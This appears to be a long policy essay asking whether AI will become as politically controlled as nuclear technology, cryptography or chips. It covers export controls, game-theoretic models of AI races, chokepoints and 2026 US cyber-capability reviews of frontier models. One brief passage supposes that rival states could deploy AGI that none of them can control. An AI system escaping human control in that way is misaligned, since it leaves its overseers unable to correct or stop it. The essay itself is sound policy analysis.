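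The Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, funded the internet's forerunner from the 1960s. The National Science Foundation then ran the main American network for universities, and in 1995 it handed the traffic over to commercial networks. *Silicon Politics*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how the Clinton White House and the Republican Congress, which agreed on little else, both liked the idea that information should flow freely online. They let the internet industry regulate itself.

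This was a retreat from directing the technology, though not necessarily from using it. Farrell and Newman's point about the privatised internet applies here. China also considered the network political enough to build a national filtering system. But in the United States in 1999, nobody needed a licence to start a website, and investors were paying for most of what was online.

### The federal share of research

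Computing was part of a much wider change in who pays for American technology. The table shows the federal share of all US spending on research and development. The figures up to 2022 come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025), and some are calculated from its rounded data.

| Year | Federal share of US research and development |
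|---|---|
| 1953 | 53% |
| 1964 | 67% |
| 1975 | 52% |
| 1985 | 46% |
| 2000 | 25% |
| 2010 | 31% |
| 2022 | 18% |
| 2024 (estimate) | 19% |

The federal share of US research and development funding peaked in 1964, during the race to the Moon. Business overtook the federal government as the largest funder in 1980 and now pays for about three-quarters of the total. The latest official estimate, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, is that the federal government funded $148 billion of the $792 billion total in 2024, both in 2017 dollars.

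US federal funding nearly doubled after inflation between 1964 and 2024, from $78 billion to $148 billion, but business funding grew much faster. The government remains the largest funder of basic research, with 40.6 per cent of the total in 2024, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*. So a young technology may still depend heavily on public money, even if companies pay for nearly everything by the time it has customers.

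The series covers only the funding test, but a government can stop paying for a technology and still decide who may have it, as with cryptography and semiconductors.

### Cryptography

Cryptography, the design of codes and ciphers, was at first about as political as the atomic bomb. For decades after the Second World War, American intelligence agencies employed most of the country's best cryptographers and kept their work secret. In 1946, some of the Navy's wartime specialists founded a company, Engineering Research Associates. According to the National Research Council, the Navy was in effect privatising its cryptography organisation to avoid losing its experts when the war ended. Encryption was on the US Munitions List with tanks and missiles, and exporting it required a licence from the State Department.

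The agencies began to lose their monopoly on cryptography in 1976, when two researchers outside government, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published a way for strangers to agree on a secret key even if someone was tapping the line. Around the same time, businesses began to need encryption, first for bank transfers and later for online shopping.

Officials tried to satisfy these customers by letting companies export weak encryption. The strength of a cipher depends partly on the length of its key, measured in bits. There are 2ⁿ possible keys of *n* bits, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. In the early 1990s American companies could easily get permission to export software with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possibilities. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a student in France, broke a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days, using spare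 time on other people's computers. The version for American customers had 128-bit keys, which allow 2⁸⁸ times as many possibilities, far too many to try.

The Clinton administration also proposed a compromise in 1993, the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but the government would hold a copy of each chip's key for use with legal authority. Hardly anyone wanted to buy a telephone on those terms. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could disable the government's access and keep the strong encryption.

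The US export rules, which treated encryption software as a munition, were also becoming hard to justify. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors spent three years investigating whether he had exported munitions without a licence, and closed the case in 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, which people could legally send to Europe. Another cryptographer, Daniel Bernstein, sued for the right to publish a cipher he had written. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges agreed with him that source code was protected speech, but the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

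President Clinton moved commercial encryption off the Munitions List in 1996. In January 2000 new rules let companies export most retail encryption, however strong, after a single review. By then foreign firms also sold strong encryption, so the controls were costing American firms sales without keeping it from anyone who wanted it. Online shops also needed encryption that criminals couldn't break. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using the weak ciphers made for export under the old controls.

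The government may have had less to lose than it claimed. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a National Security Agency programme, costing about $250 million a year, that included efforts to weaken commercial encryption. American officials had mostly given up deciding who could have cryptography, but they were still trying to read encrypted messages. Access to cryptography had become much less political, although much government work on ciphers was still meant to gain an advantage over rivals.

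### Semiconductors

The government was the first big customer for microchips, as it had been for computers. According to Communications of the ACM, government contracts made up more than 80 per cent of the early business of Fairchild Semiconductor, the company from which much of Silicon Valley descends. Large orders for the Apollo programme brought prices down, and by the end of the 1960s chipmakers had a commercial market. After that, governments argued more about which countries should have or make chips than about paying for them.

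The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which included the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan, tried to keep advanced technology from the Soviet bloc. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) traces the policy to NATO's reliance on better weapons, since it couldn't match the Soviet bloc's numbers of troops and weapons at an acceptable cost. NATO would lose that advantage if Western companies sold the same technology to Moscow. CoCom's members had no treaty, but from 1949 to 1994 they met in Paris and negotiated lists of restricted goods, including many with both civilian and military uses.

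Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, find it hard to judge how well the controls worked. The West kept its lead, and a Pentagon official who had directed the American controls estimated in 1978 that the controls on electronics had contributed to a lead of about two to five years. A few years later, the CIA reported that weak enforcement had allowed the Soviets to catch up faster than expected in using chips in weapons. Lind and Mastanduno think the controls probably helped, but that the Soviet economy was held back more by its inability to absorb and spread technology. They also cite the historian Chris Miller's argument that copying American chips kept the Soviets behind because the originals were improving so quickly.

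Some companies also evaded the controls. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had new propellers that made them quieter and harder to track. Investigators found that Toshiba of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway had sold the Soviets advanced milling machinery in breach of the rules.

Another problem was that the lists kept growing. In 1976 a report for the Pentagon argued that the United States should control know-how as well as products. It warned that even ordinary commercial use of computers would improve the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington pressed its allies to tighten restrictions on personal computers, including models in common commercial use. The argument had some logic, since people who use computers at work do learn about them. But there was no obvious limit to what it could justify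 restricting, and allies would have to give up sales of everyday goods for a very indirect military benefit. In 1996 CoCom's members and many other countries, including Russia, set up a looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, which keeps a common list but lets each government decide what to sell.

The other major semiconductor dispute was between the United States and its ally Japan. Between 1978 and 1986, the American share of the market for DRAMs, the standard memory chips in computers, fell from 70 to 20 per cent, while Japan's rose from under 30 to about 75 per cent (Irwin 1996, *The U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Trade Conflict*). American chipmakers accused Japanese firms of dumping, which roughly means selling abroad at unfairly low prices, and of keeping foreigners out of Japan's home market.

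In the 1986 agreement, Japan promised to stop the dumping in the United States and elsewhere. In a secret side letter, it acknowledged the American industry's expectation that foreign firms would have slightly more than 20 per cent of the Japanese market within five years. The Japanese government could not directly force companies to comply, so it used directives and export licences to press them to cut output. When the US government thought progress was too slow, President Reagan put 100 per cent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese imports.

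Foreign firms reached a 20.2 per cent share in Japan at the end of 1992, which surprised almost everyone. The deal's price floor went badly for the Americans. With less supply, Japanese producers reportedly made $1.2 billion in 1988 on a single generation of memory chips. The high prices also helped South Korean companies enter the business, but the American firms that had left didn't come back. Baldwin (1994) concludes in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* that the price floor harmed American industry more than Japanese industry. Japanese firms made about 90 per cent of the memory chips it protected, and Japanese computer makers had cheaper parts than their foreign competitors because the floor didn't apply inside Japan.

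The dispute also divided American companies. Micron, an Idaho chipmaker with sales about one five-hundredth of IBM's, filed the first dumping complaint in 1985. Companies such as IBM, which bought more chips than they sold, had kept the industry's trade association from filing one. Once prices rose, IBM, Hewlett-Packard and other computer makers formed their own lobby, and the two governments dropped the dumping rules when they renegotiated the agreement in 1991. Irwin credits the American industry's recovery mainly to its move from memory chips to products such as microprocessors, and says the agreement had little to do with it.

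### Depth and breadth

The table below gives each technology two scores, one for when it was at or near its most political and one for a later period. "Partly" means that governments and private actors shared the role, or that power was one purpose among several. The scores are judgements about the United States.

| Technology and period | Funding | Direction | Access | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
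| Nuclear technology, 1946–54 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civil nuclear power, after 1964 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Computing, 1950s | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Computing and the internet, late 1990s | Partly | No | Mostly no | Partly |
| Cryptography, before 1976 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cryptography, after 2000 | Mostly no | Mostly no | Mostly no | Yes |
| Semiconductors, early 1960s | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
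| Semiconductors, late 1980s | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |

Two of the four technologies were once fully political. In 1946, the United States government owned all the plutonium in the country and could seek the death penalty for anyone who shared how to make it. It is hard to imagine a government controlling AI more completely, so if the politicisation of AI becomes unprecedented, it will have to be in some way other than the degree of government control.

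Politicisation varies in depth and breadth. Depth is how many of the four tests a technology meets, and how strongly. Breadth is how much of the economy and ordinary life the political control reaches. The politicisation of nuclear technology was as deep as possible but narrow. A farmer or a dentist could ignore the Atomic Energy Act because neither had any use for fissionable material. AI is a general-purpose technology, which people use for schoolwork, medicine, accounts and software as well as for war. If a government directed and rationed it for reasons of power, the control would also affect people in ordinary jobs, such as dentists.

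Electricity is the obvious earlier candidate for both depth and breadth. Lenin declared in 1920 that communism was Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country. The Soviet state planned and paid for the power stations and decided which factories had priority, so electricity there was both deeply and broadly political. But the same state also planned the production of shoes, so the example is better evidence about Soviet government than about electricity. Electricity also scored low on one part of the access test, since leading countries made little effort to keep it from their rivals. The American company General Electric, for example, supplied generators for the Soviet dam on the Dnieper.

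Electricity was political in the United States too. Franklin Roosevelt's government built dams in the Tennessee Valley and lent money to bring power lines to farms, while private utilities fought it in court. Electricity reached everyone and was politicised, but it wasn't fully political, because most Americans still bought it from private companies under public regulation.

The computer met the two conditions at different times. It was most political in the 1950s, when it was so rare that an Army laboratory could survey every electronic stored-program computer in use in the United States. By the time it reached most offices and homes, the government was one customer among many. CoCom tried to control personal computers after they had spread, but its restrictions applied to sales to the Soviet bloc and did not affect buyers in the United States.

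Outside planned economies, none of these technologies was both fully political and in general use, so AI would be the first. The combination may be missing because it is very hard for a government to keep a technology with millions of civilian users to itself.

### Why politics receded in some cases

Civilian demand explains most of the change in funding. Computer companies didn't need Pentagon funding once banks, airlines and shops were buying their machines. The federal share of computer research and development fell during the Cold War, so the end of the rivalry can't have caused the decline. Nuclear power had no such market in 1954, and the government had to coax companies into it.

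New users also lobbied against government restrictions. Computer makers helped end the dumping rules on memory chips, and software companies wanted to sell strong encryption abroad. Plutonium had no comparable group of civilian customers in 1946. But businesses that feel threatened by foreign competitors may ask for more government involvement, and chipmakers had won protection from their own government before the computer makers succeeded.

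Rivalry had more influence on access. CoCom ended after the Soviet Union collapsed, and the United States relaxed its encryption rules in the same decade, when it had no rival of similar strength, so it is hard to tell how much commerce contributed to these changes. The 1954 Atomic Energy Act is a useful check because it loosened control during a fierce rivalry.

Ease of copying also mattered. Export officers can do little to stop a cipher from spreading once a book containing it is abroad, but enrichment plants and advanced chips both depend on rare equipment that a government can monitor.

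This may be why strong controls returned for chips but not for encryption as rivalry with China grew. Lind and Mastanduno recount that the first Trump administration cut the Chinese telecoms company Huawei off from American chip technology, and that the Biden administration extended the controls to China's whole semiconductor industry. By then chips were in cars, telephones and washing machines, so widespread use had not kept them free of political control. But the controls applied mainly to foreigners and to the most advanced chips, and Americans could still buy everyday goods containing chips without government permission.

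## Does rivalry between states force governments to control AI?

People who expect AI to become fully political think that rivalry between states, which brought back strict controls on chips, will affect AI even more strongly. They expect that a government that would rather leave AI to companies will have to take control of it, because another state might otherwise get ahead.

Many governments will choose to control some AI for reasons of power, but it is doubtful that rivalry forces them to. It is much harder to show that a government would lose out to rival states if it declined.

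### What makes a technology strategic?

Officials often call a technology "strategic" when they want money or protection for it, and they seldom say what they mean. Ding and Dafoe (2020), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, proposed a definition. They count an asset as strategic if it needs attention from the highest levels of the state, because companies and individual branches of the armed forces would handle it badly for the country as a whole. They put this as a formula:

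strategic level = importance × externality × nationalisation

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person making the decision, such as factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. Here it means any gain or loss to the country that the firm or navy buying the asset does not take into account. Nationalisation in this formula means the degree to which the externality favours one country over its rivals, not state ownership.

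Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them isn't strategic. Infantry need machine guns, but most countries can easily build or buy them, so ordinary purchasing is enough. Basic medical research is important and companies invest too little in it, but rivals soon benefit from the discoveries. A new brewing technique might give the first firm to master it a lasting advantage without changing the balance of power. Even nuclear weapons can score low if the state already fully controls them. Such weapons are fully political by the four tests, but on this theory they may require no further intervention.

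Ding and Dafoe describe three "logics", or kinds of externality. One of these, the cumulative logic, applies where early success makes later success easier and latecomers face high barriers. Their example is aircraft engines, where Chinese defence firms still lagged behind the best makers despite government support, because the research is expensive and the skills take years to learn.

The infrastructure logic applies to assets that improve many other things, so those who pay for them don't collect all the benefit. The German navy, for example, began work on radar in the early 1930s and at first had better sets than the British, but it told the air force nothing. When British bombers attacked two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters went up. The British had meanwhile built radar into an air defence system that tracked enemy aircraft and kept everyone's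 information up to date.

The dependency logic applies to goods with few suppliers and few substitutes, because an enemy could cut off the supply. In the First World War, Germany needed nitrates for explosives, and almost 80 per cent of the world's supply came from Chile. A British blockade stopped Germany from importing Chilean nitrates, and Germany might have lost much earlier if its chemists hadn't found a way to make synthetic nitrogen.

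These logics can conflict. When Winston Churchill considered converting the Royal Navy from coal to oil, he had to weigh faster ships with a longer range against depending on distant oilfields instead of Britain's plentiful coal.

Ding and Dafoe looked at American policy in the 1980s and early 1990s, when officials feared Japan, and found that the government was poor at identifying strategic assets. A panel set up in 1990 to name the country's critical technologies gave no criteria, which left the choice to the opinions of 13 people. The Commerce Department reported a trade deficit in high-tech industries, but its figures included scales and cash registers because these came under "Office and Computing Machines". When analysts counted high-tech products instead of industries, a deficit of $17 billion for 1985–88 became a surplus of $3.5 billion. Hardly anyone in the Pentagon was watching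 Avtex, a clothing-fibre company that was the only maker of a rayon needed for missiles and rockets. When Avtex announced in 1988 that it was closing, officials had to negotiate a deal to keep it open.

Ding and Dafoe's theory is about when leaders should intervene, so it can't show that rivalry makes them intervene. The case of cash registers is some evidence that rivalry leads them to intervene in the wrong places. Ding and Dafoe also warn against moving directly from calling something strategic to planning an industry around it, because governments overspend, attract lobbyists and back the wrong firms.

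### A frontier model and a shopping chatbot

The table applies the formula to a frontier model and to a clothes shop's chatbot that recommends shoes and handles returns. The scores are rough judgements.

| | Frontier model | Shopping chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | High: software, research, intelligence work, cyberattacks | Low: customers could use a search box |
| Cumulative externality | Uncertain: strong only if a lead helps to produce the next one | Weak |
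| Infrastructure externality | Strong: many industries and armed services can use it | Weak: the shop keeps most of the benefit |
| Dependency externality | Moderate: foreign users could lose access, but some could switch | Weak: there are many suppliers |
| Nationalisation | Disputed | Low |

The chatbot isn't strategic, however fierce the rivalry. Whether the frontier model is strategic depends almost entirely on the last row. If an American company sells its model worldwide, and foreign developers release something similar within months, much of the benefit goes to other countries, including rivals. The model would then be very important but only moderately strategic.

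Ding and Dafoe thought the infrastructure logic mattered most for AI, although the dependency logic got most of the attention. On that view, a government should worry less about who might cut off its chips and more about whether its hospitals, factories and armed forces can use AI at all. They expected that early leads would be hard to keep in military uses that draw directly on open civilian research, such as recognising objects in reconnaissance photographs. Leads might last longer in complex weapons, where an army has to combine AI with many other things.

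The two products also differ in how familiar they are to people. Max predicts that people resist alarming talk about AI when it contradicts what they know from their own work. A shop assistant who has seen the chatbot make obvious mistakes won't easily believe that it threatens the nation. Hardly anyone has such experience of a secret or future system, so people are less likely to resist when a minister calls it a matter of survival.

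But the shop may well rent the frontier model to run its chatbot. Ding and Dafoe leave open whether "strategic" should describe a single component, a technique or a whole sector. The choice matters a great deal for AI, because a government that labelled the whole sector strategic would be regulating software that recommends shoes, much as the Commerce Department ended up counting cash registers.

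### When does control pay?

Suppose two equally matched states must each decide whether to control AI or leave it to companies. One of them will gain a lead worth *V*, and each starts with an even chance of getting it. Control brings a state losses worth *c*, from public spending, lost investment and engineers who leave. It raises the state's chance of the lead by *d* and lowers its rival's chance by the same amount. The expected gain from control is *dV*, so a state will control AI if *dV* is greater than *c*.

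Let *V* be 100, *d* 0.2 and *c* 5. A state that takes control while its rival does not has a 70 per cent chance of a lead worth 100. Subtracting the cost of 5 gives an expected payoff of 65. The table shows all four outcomes.

| | B leaves AI alone | B controls AI |
|---|---|---|
| **A leaves AI alone** | A 50, B 50 | A 30, B 65 |
| **A controls AI** | A 65, B 30 | A 45, B 45 |

A gains 15 by taking control, whatever B does. It gets 65 instead of 50 if B does not take control, and 45 instead of 30 if B does. B is in the same position, so both take control and each ends up with 45, which is 5 less than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is the best argument that rivalry forces governments to control AI, because two sensible leaders would still produce a result they both dislike.

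Now let *V* be 20 and *d* be 0.1. Control brings an expected gain of 2 but still costs 5, so neither state imposes it. The states' rivalry is unchanged, but the prize is smaller and control adds less to the chance of winning it.

The total value of a lead depends as much on how long it lasts as on its value per year. A lead worth 20 a year must last five years to be worth 100. With *d* at 0.2 and *c* at 5, control is worthwhile only if the lead lasts more than 15 months. A state that expects its rival to catch up in six months should therefore not control AI, even though it would benefit from the lead until then.

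The sign of *d* isn't certain either. If officials would run a laboratory worse than its founders do, taking it over lowers the country's chance of a lead, so a bigger prize gives the government more reason to stay out. Different kinds of control also have different costs and effects. Nationalising a laboratory might cost a great deal and achieve little, while restricting a rival's supply of chips might be fairly cheap and slow the rival considerably. Rivalry could therefore make access to AI very political while companies continue to fund and direct its development.

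The argument that rivalry compels control thus depends on how much a lead is worth and how long it lasts, and writers differ enormously on both. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* takes the extreme view that the first state to get AGI could keep its monopoly almost indefinitely, with fatal results for the loser. Washington and Beijing would then each have reason to launch a system they knew to be unsafe, for fear that the other would launch first. If *V* is that large, almost any sacrifice is justified for a slightly better chance of winning, so the conclusion that rivalry compels control follows easily from the assumption.

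The assumption that the winner of an AI race could completely dominate the losers is weak, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years, yet it could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union. Leads in AI have also been short. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites Stanford University's 2025 AI Index, which found that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from nine to two per cent in thirteen months.

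That figure is old by the standards of AI. A small gap in test scores can also hide a large gap in power, because a country with more chips can run more copies of a similar model. Still, the best Chinese open-weight models remain only months behind in late 2026. A lead could last much longer only if AI sped up its own development far more than anyone has yet shown.

### Turning networks into leverage

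A government that expects no decisive lead may still want control of AI, because it can use access to it to watch or hurt other countries. In *Weaponised interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explained how ordinary business creates this opportunity. They pointed out that global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers join the system everyone else already uses and leaving is expensive unless others leave too. Many people had expected globalisation to spread power instead, since countries that trade depend on one another.

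SWIFT, the messaging service that banks use to arrange international payments, is their clearest case. American and European banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system that one New York bank was developing. They put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London. When it began sending messages in 1977, about 500 firms in 22 countries used it. By 2016 it linked about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year. The banks built it to make messages cheaper and safer, but governments could also use it against one another.

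A state with authority over a hub can read what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe everyone. It can also shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. For example, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks in 2012, after the European Union imposed sanctions with strong American encouragement.

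A state can use a hub on its territory only if it has the laws and agencies to do so. The United States could collect enormous amounts of information from internet companies and undersea cables, but it had no legal means of making those companies cut off other countries. The European Union had SWIFT's headquarters but no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, so it could act only when all its members agreed. Some markets have no hub. Farrell and Newman think the international oil market, for example, now has too many sellers for any one state to control.

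The company that runs a frontier model can see what its customers ask and can cut them off, so in principle a government could use it for surveillance and exclusion. However, exclusion requires a near-monopoly, as the sanctions scholar Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs*. He notes that the dollar is on one side of nearly 90 per cent of foreign exchange transactions, that Nvidia has more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips, and that China refines roughly 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. No developer dominates frontier models to that extent. Washington could order all American developers to cut off a country at once, but users there could turn to open-weight models, so chips are a better chokepoint than models.

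Using a chokepoint also weakens it. When the US government barred American suppliers from selling to the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, the Chinese government began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. Vladimir Putin had said in 2014 that the Americans, by using sanctions politically, were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Ding and Dafoe describe a similar problem with chipmaking machines. American firms had about half the world market, and if they lost their Chinese customers, European and Japanese competitors could take those sales and invest the revenue in better machines.

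Countries targeted with economic weapons also learn to retaliate. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs, Farrell and Newman write that the United States is now discovering what it is like when other countries use these weapons against it.

Losing access to chips comes closer to forcing a government to control AI than the race for a lead does. A government that has lost its supply, or expects to, has a strong reason to pay for its own, whatever it thinks about superintelligence. The country that holds the chokepoint has more choice. When it uses the chokepoint, it makes the technology political for everyone else, so political control can spread from one country to another even if no one expects AGI.

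This kind of leverage also gives a government a reason to regulate its own companies lightly. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* argues that states often have an incentive to rely on powerful corporations instead of constraining them. A government that draws power from a company's dominance abroad will be reluctant to break up that company or slow it down at home.

### Do leaders choose the race?

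Critics of the race argument sometimes accuse its supporters of technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own path and societies can only adapt. If determinism is wrong about AI, people started the race and could stop it.

*An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) warned that race rhetoric would make conflict more likely and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. But it accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as China's ambition to lead the world in AI.

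Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, later took a harder line. In his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, he concluded that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Many prominent promoters of the race story stand to gain from it through investment or lighter regulation, according to a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

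According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, important members of the Biden administration came to believe after the release of ChatGPT that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. In the two-state example, this means they believed *V* was huge. They then set out to slow China down by restricting its access to chips.

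The rivalry may still be real. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites a Bank of China announcement of one trillion yuan in investment, and a report that Beijing had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States for security reasons. A government that does these things takes AI seriously as a matter of power. But it may be aiming at better factories and drones rather than AGI, and Ó hÉigeartaigh's criticism is strongest against the claim that both countries are pursuing the same goal.

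Rhetoric matters most when both governments fear falling behind more than they want to get ahead. Suppose a state gains only 4 by getting ahead, loses 20 by falling behind, and still loses 5 by taking control of AI. If its rival holds back, taking control would leave it 1 worse off, so it holds back too. If its rival has taken control, it would lose 20 by doing nothing but only 5 by following, so it follows. Mutual restraint and a race are therefore both stable. Which one happens depends on what each government expects the other to do, and a speech announcing a race can change those expectations. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes this point about China, which might feel compelled to race if the idea of a race becomes widely accepted, even if it isn't racing now.

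Governments have misjudged their rivals' technological progress before. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several Manhattan Project scientists later thought they had lacked caution largely because of mistaken estimates of German and Soviet progress. The paper also says that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese progress in AI. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that caused American technology shares to fall sharply, commentators spoke of a "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. Later analysis suggested that simply extending existing trends would have predicted the model's performance.

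### Race language and official texts

If the race were mainly a matter of talk, researchers should be able to measure the talk. Guo and Zhang's comparison of European, American and Chinese official texts measured something close to it. To find which terms went together, they moved a window of 15 words or fixed phrases through the texts. Then they scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two terms appear together with how often chance alone would produce the pair:

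NPMI(*x*, *y*) = ln[ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ] / −ln *p*(*x*, *y*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of windows containing the term *x*, and *p*(*x*, *y*) is the share containing both terms. A score of 0 means the terms appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they always appear together.

On this scale, the link between "safety" and "health" scored 0.517 in the European network, the link between "safety" and "robustness" scored 0.383 in the American network, and the link between *anquan* and "stability" scored only 0.242 in the Chinese network. Guo and Zhang also measured the share of other terms in the network that each term connected to. The term with the most connections was "risk" in the American network (about 39 per cent of the other terms), "high risk" in the European network (about 37 per cent) and *anquan* in the Chinese network (about 29 per cent).

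The lists of leading terms include several about security, and the Chinese list has a word for "threateningness", but none of the lists contains a word for a race, a rival or a foreign country. This is modest evidence that governments don't write their AI rules in terms of a race with other countries, even when their leaders talk that way.

This evidence is only modest because Guo and Zhang chose texts about governing AI, such as the EU's AI Act, an executive order by President Biden and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. Export rules or defence plans would probably have contained different words. The American AI Action Plan of 2025, a strategy rather than a set of rules, has "Winning the Race" in its title. Word counts also can't reveal motives, since an official may restrict something to weaken a rival and describe it as managing risk.

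### Giving up safety rules for speed

The AI firms that invoked national security against regulation were drawing on the belief that a country must abandon safety oversight to win, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that too much regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. *Against racing to AGI* reports that OpenAI has used the race with China to argue against particular rules, including those on copyrighted material.

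The Regulation Sacrifice makes sense only if speed produces a lasting lead, safety rules slow companies down significantly, and the lead is worth more to national security than the rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* rejects all three assumptions. It cites the shrinking gap between American and Chinese systems as evidence against a lasting lead.

It is less convincing on whether rules slow companies down. It argues that good rules can encourage innovation, but much of the research it relies on concerns environmental regulation. One review it cites found that such rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. But a car maker can absorb a few months' delay more easily than an AI company whose lead is only a few months long. However, if the lead is that short, the country loses little when the company loses it.

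The argument about security is better. A country that drops its safety checks may help give everyone, including its enemies, the means to make biological weapons. According to the paper, competing states could eventually deploy AGI that none of them can control. Each country's attempt to get ahead would then make all of them less safe, as in the two-state example, except that here both governments have given up control of AI instead of taking it.

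Fear of China has led the US government to restrict who can buy chips, and has also given politicians an argument against regulating the companies that use them. On the four tests, the chip restrictions make access more political, while the argument against regulation leaves direction to the companies and gives their work a national purpose. If the same rivalry can justify both, leaders have a good deal of choice about what to control.

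### Does competition punish states that don't adapt?

Determinists reply that leaders can choose freely for a while, but competition determines which choices last. States that use an important technology poorly lose wars, markets and allies, and others copy the states that do well. The path of technology may therefore look nearly fixed over two centuries, even if it looks open in a single cabinet meeting. Japan's rulers, for example, banned overseas travel in the 1630s and kept most foreigners out for over two hundred years, but they could not continue this after American warships arrived in 1853.

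Some statistical evidence supports this. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that states adopt new technology to avoid becoming vulnerable to attack or coercion, and that competition makes leaders more willing to speed up adoption. According to PoliSciData's summary of the findings, countries adopted technologies faster when power was more evenly spread among states, and changes in the spread of power came before changes in adoption. That order is consistent with rivalry causing adoption, though other changes at the same time could explain part of the pattern.

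Pressure from rival states doesn't guarantee a response, however. In *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, Haym and Motin (2025) ask why Meiji Japan succeeded in modernising its state when Qing China failed, although both faced stronger foreign powers. They explain the difference by what each country's elite believed as well as by the threats each country faced. China suffered for its failure. It lost a war to Japan in 1895, and the dynasty fell in 1912, seventy years after Britain had defeated it in the First Opium War. Competition that works this slowly can't force a government to take over an AI laboratory by 2028, although fear of competition might persuade one to.

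Competition between states also favours whatever works, which may not be state control. A state can adopt a technology quickly without owning it or deciding who may have it. The Soviet government directed its electronics industry far more closely than the American government did, yet the Soviet industry stayed behind. If private companies develop and spread AI faster than ministries can, states under pressure from rivals will have good reason to leave much of the work to those companies.

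## How far have states taken control of frontier AI?

Private companies still build the leading AI models in the United States and China, but in 2026 both governments moved to decide who may use those models or take the technology behind them abroad. American officials forced one model off the market three days after its launch and delayed the general release of another.

### A voluntary review with secret rules

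Fear of hacking led to the American measures. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The announcement started the process that led President Trump to sign an executive order on 2 June, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

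The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires officials to design a classified test of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set a score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, decides which models qualify. The developer of a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before passing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together.

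Developers' participation in the review is voluntary. Under the order's terms, nothing in the review section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", and the order sets no penalty for developers that stay out. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that the president couldn't lawfully have made the review compulsory without an existing statute to rely on, and the order cites none.

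Just Security also noted that the 30 days run until the model goes to trusted partners, not until it goes on sale to the public. Some press reports got this wrong. The order sets no date for a public release, so the government and a developer could in theory restrict a model to approved users indefinitely.

Officials finished the framework on time, at the end of July, but kept it private. The order had classified the test but not the framework, and policymakers had expected to see the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A White House official told the outlet that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Only companies in the process received the details, leaving American allies and everyone else uninformed, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

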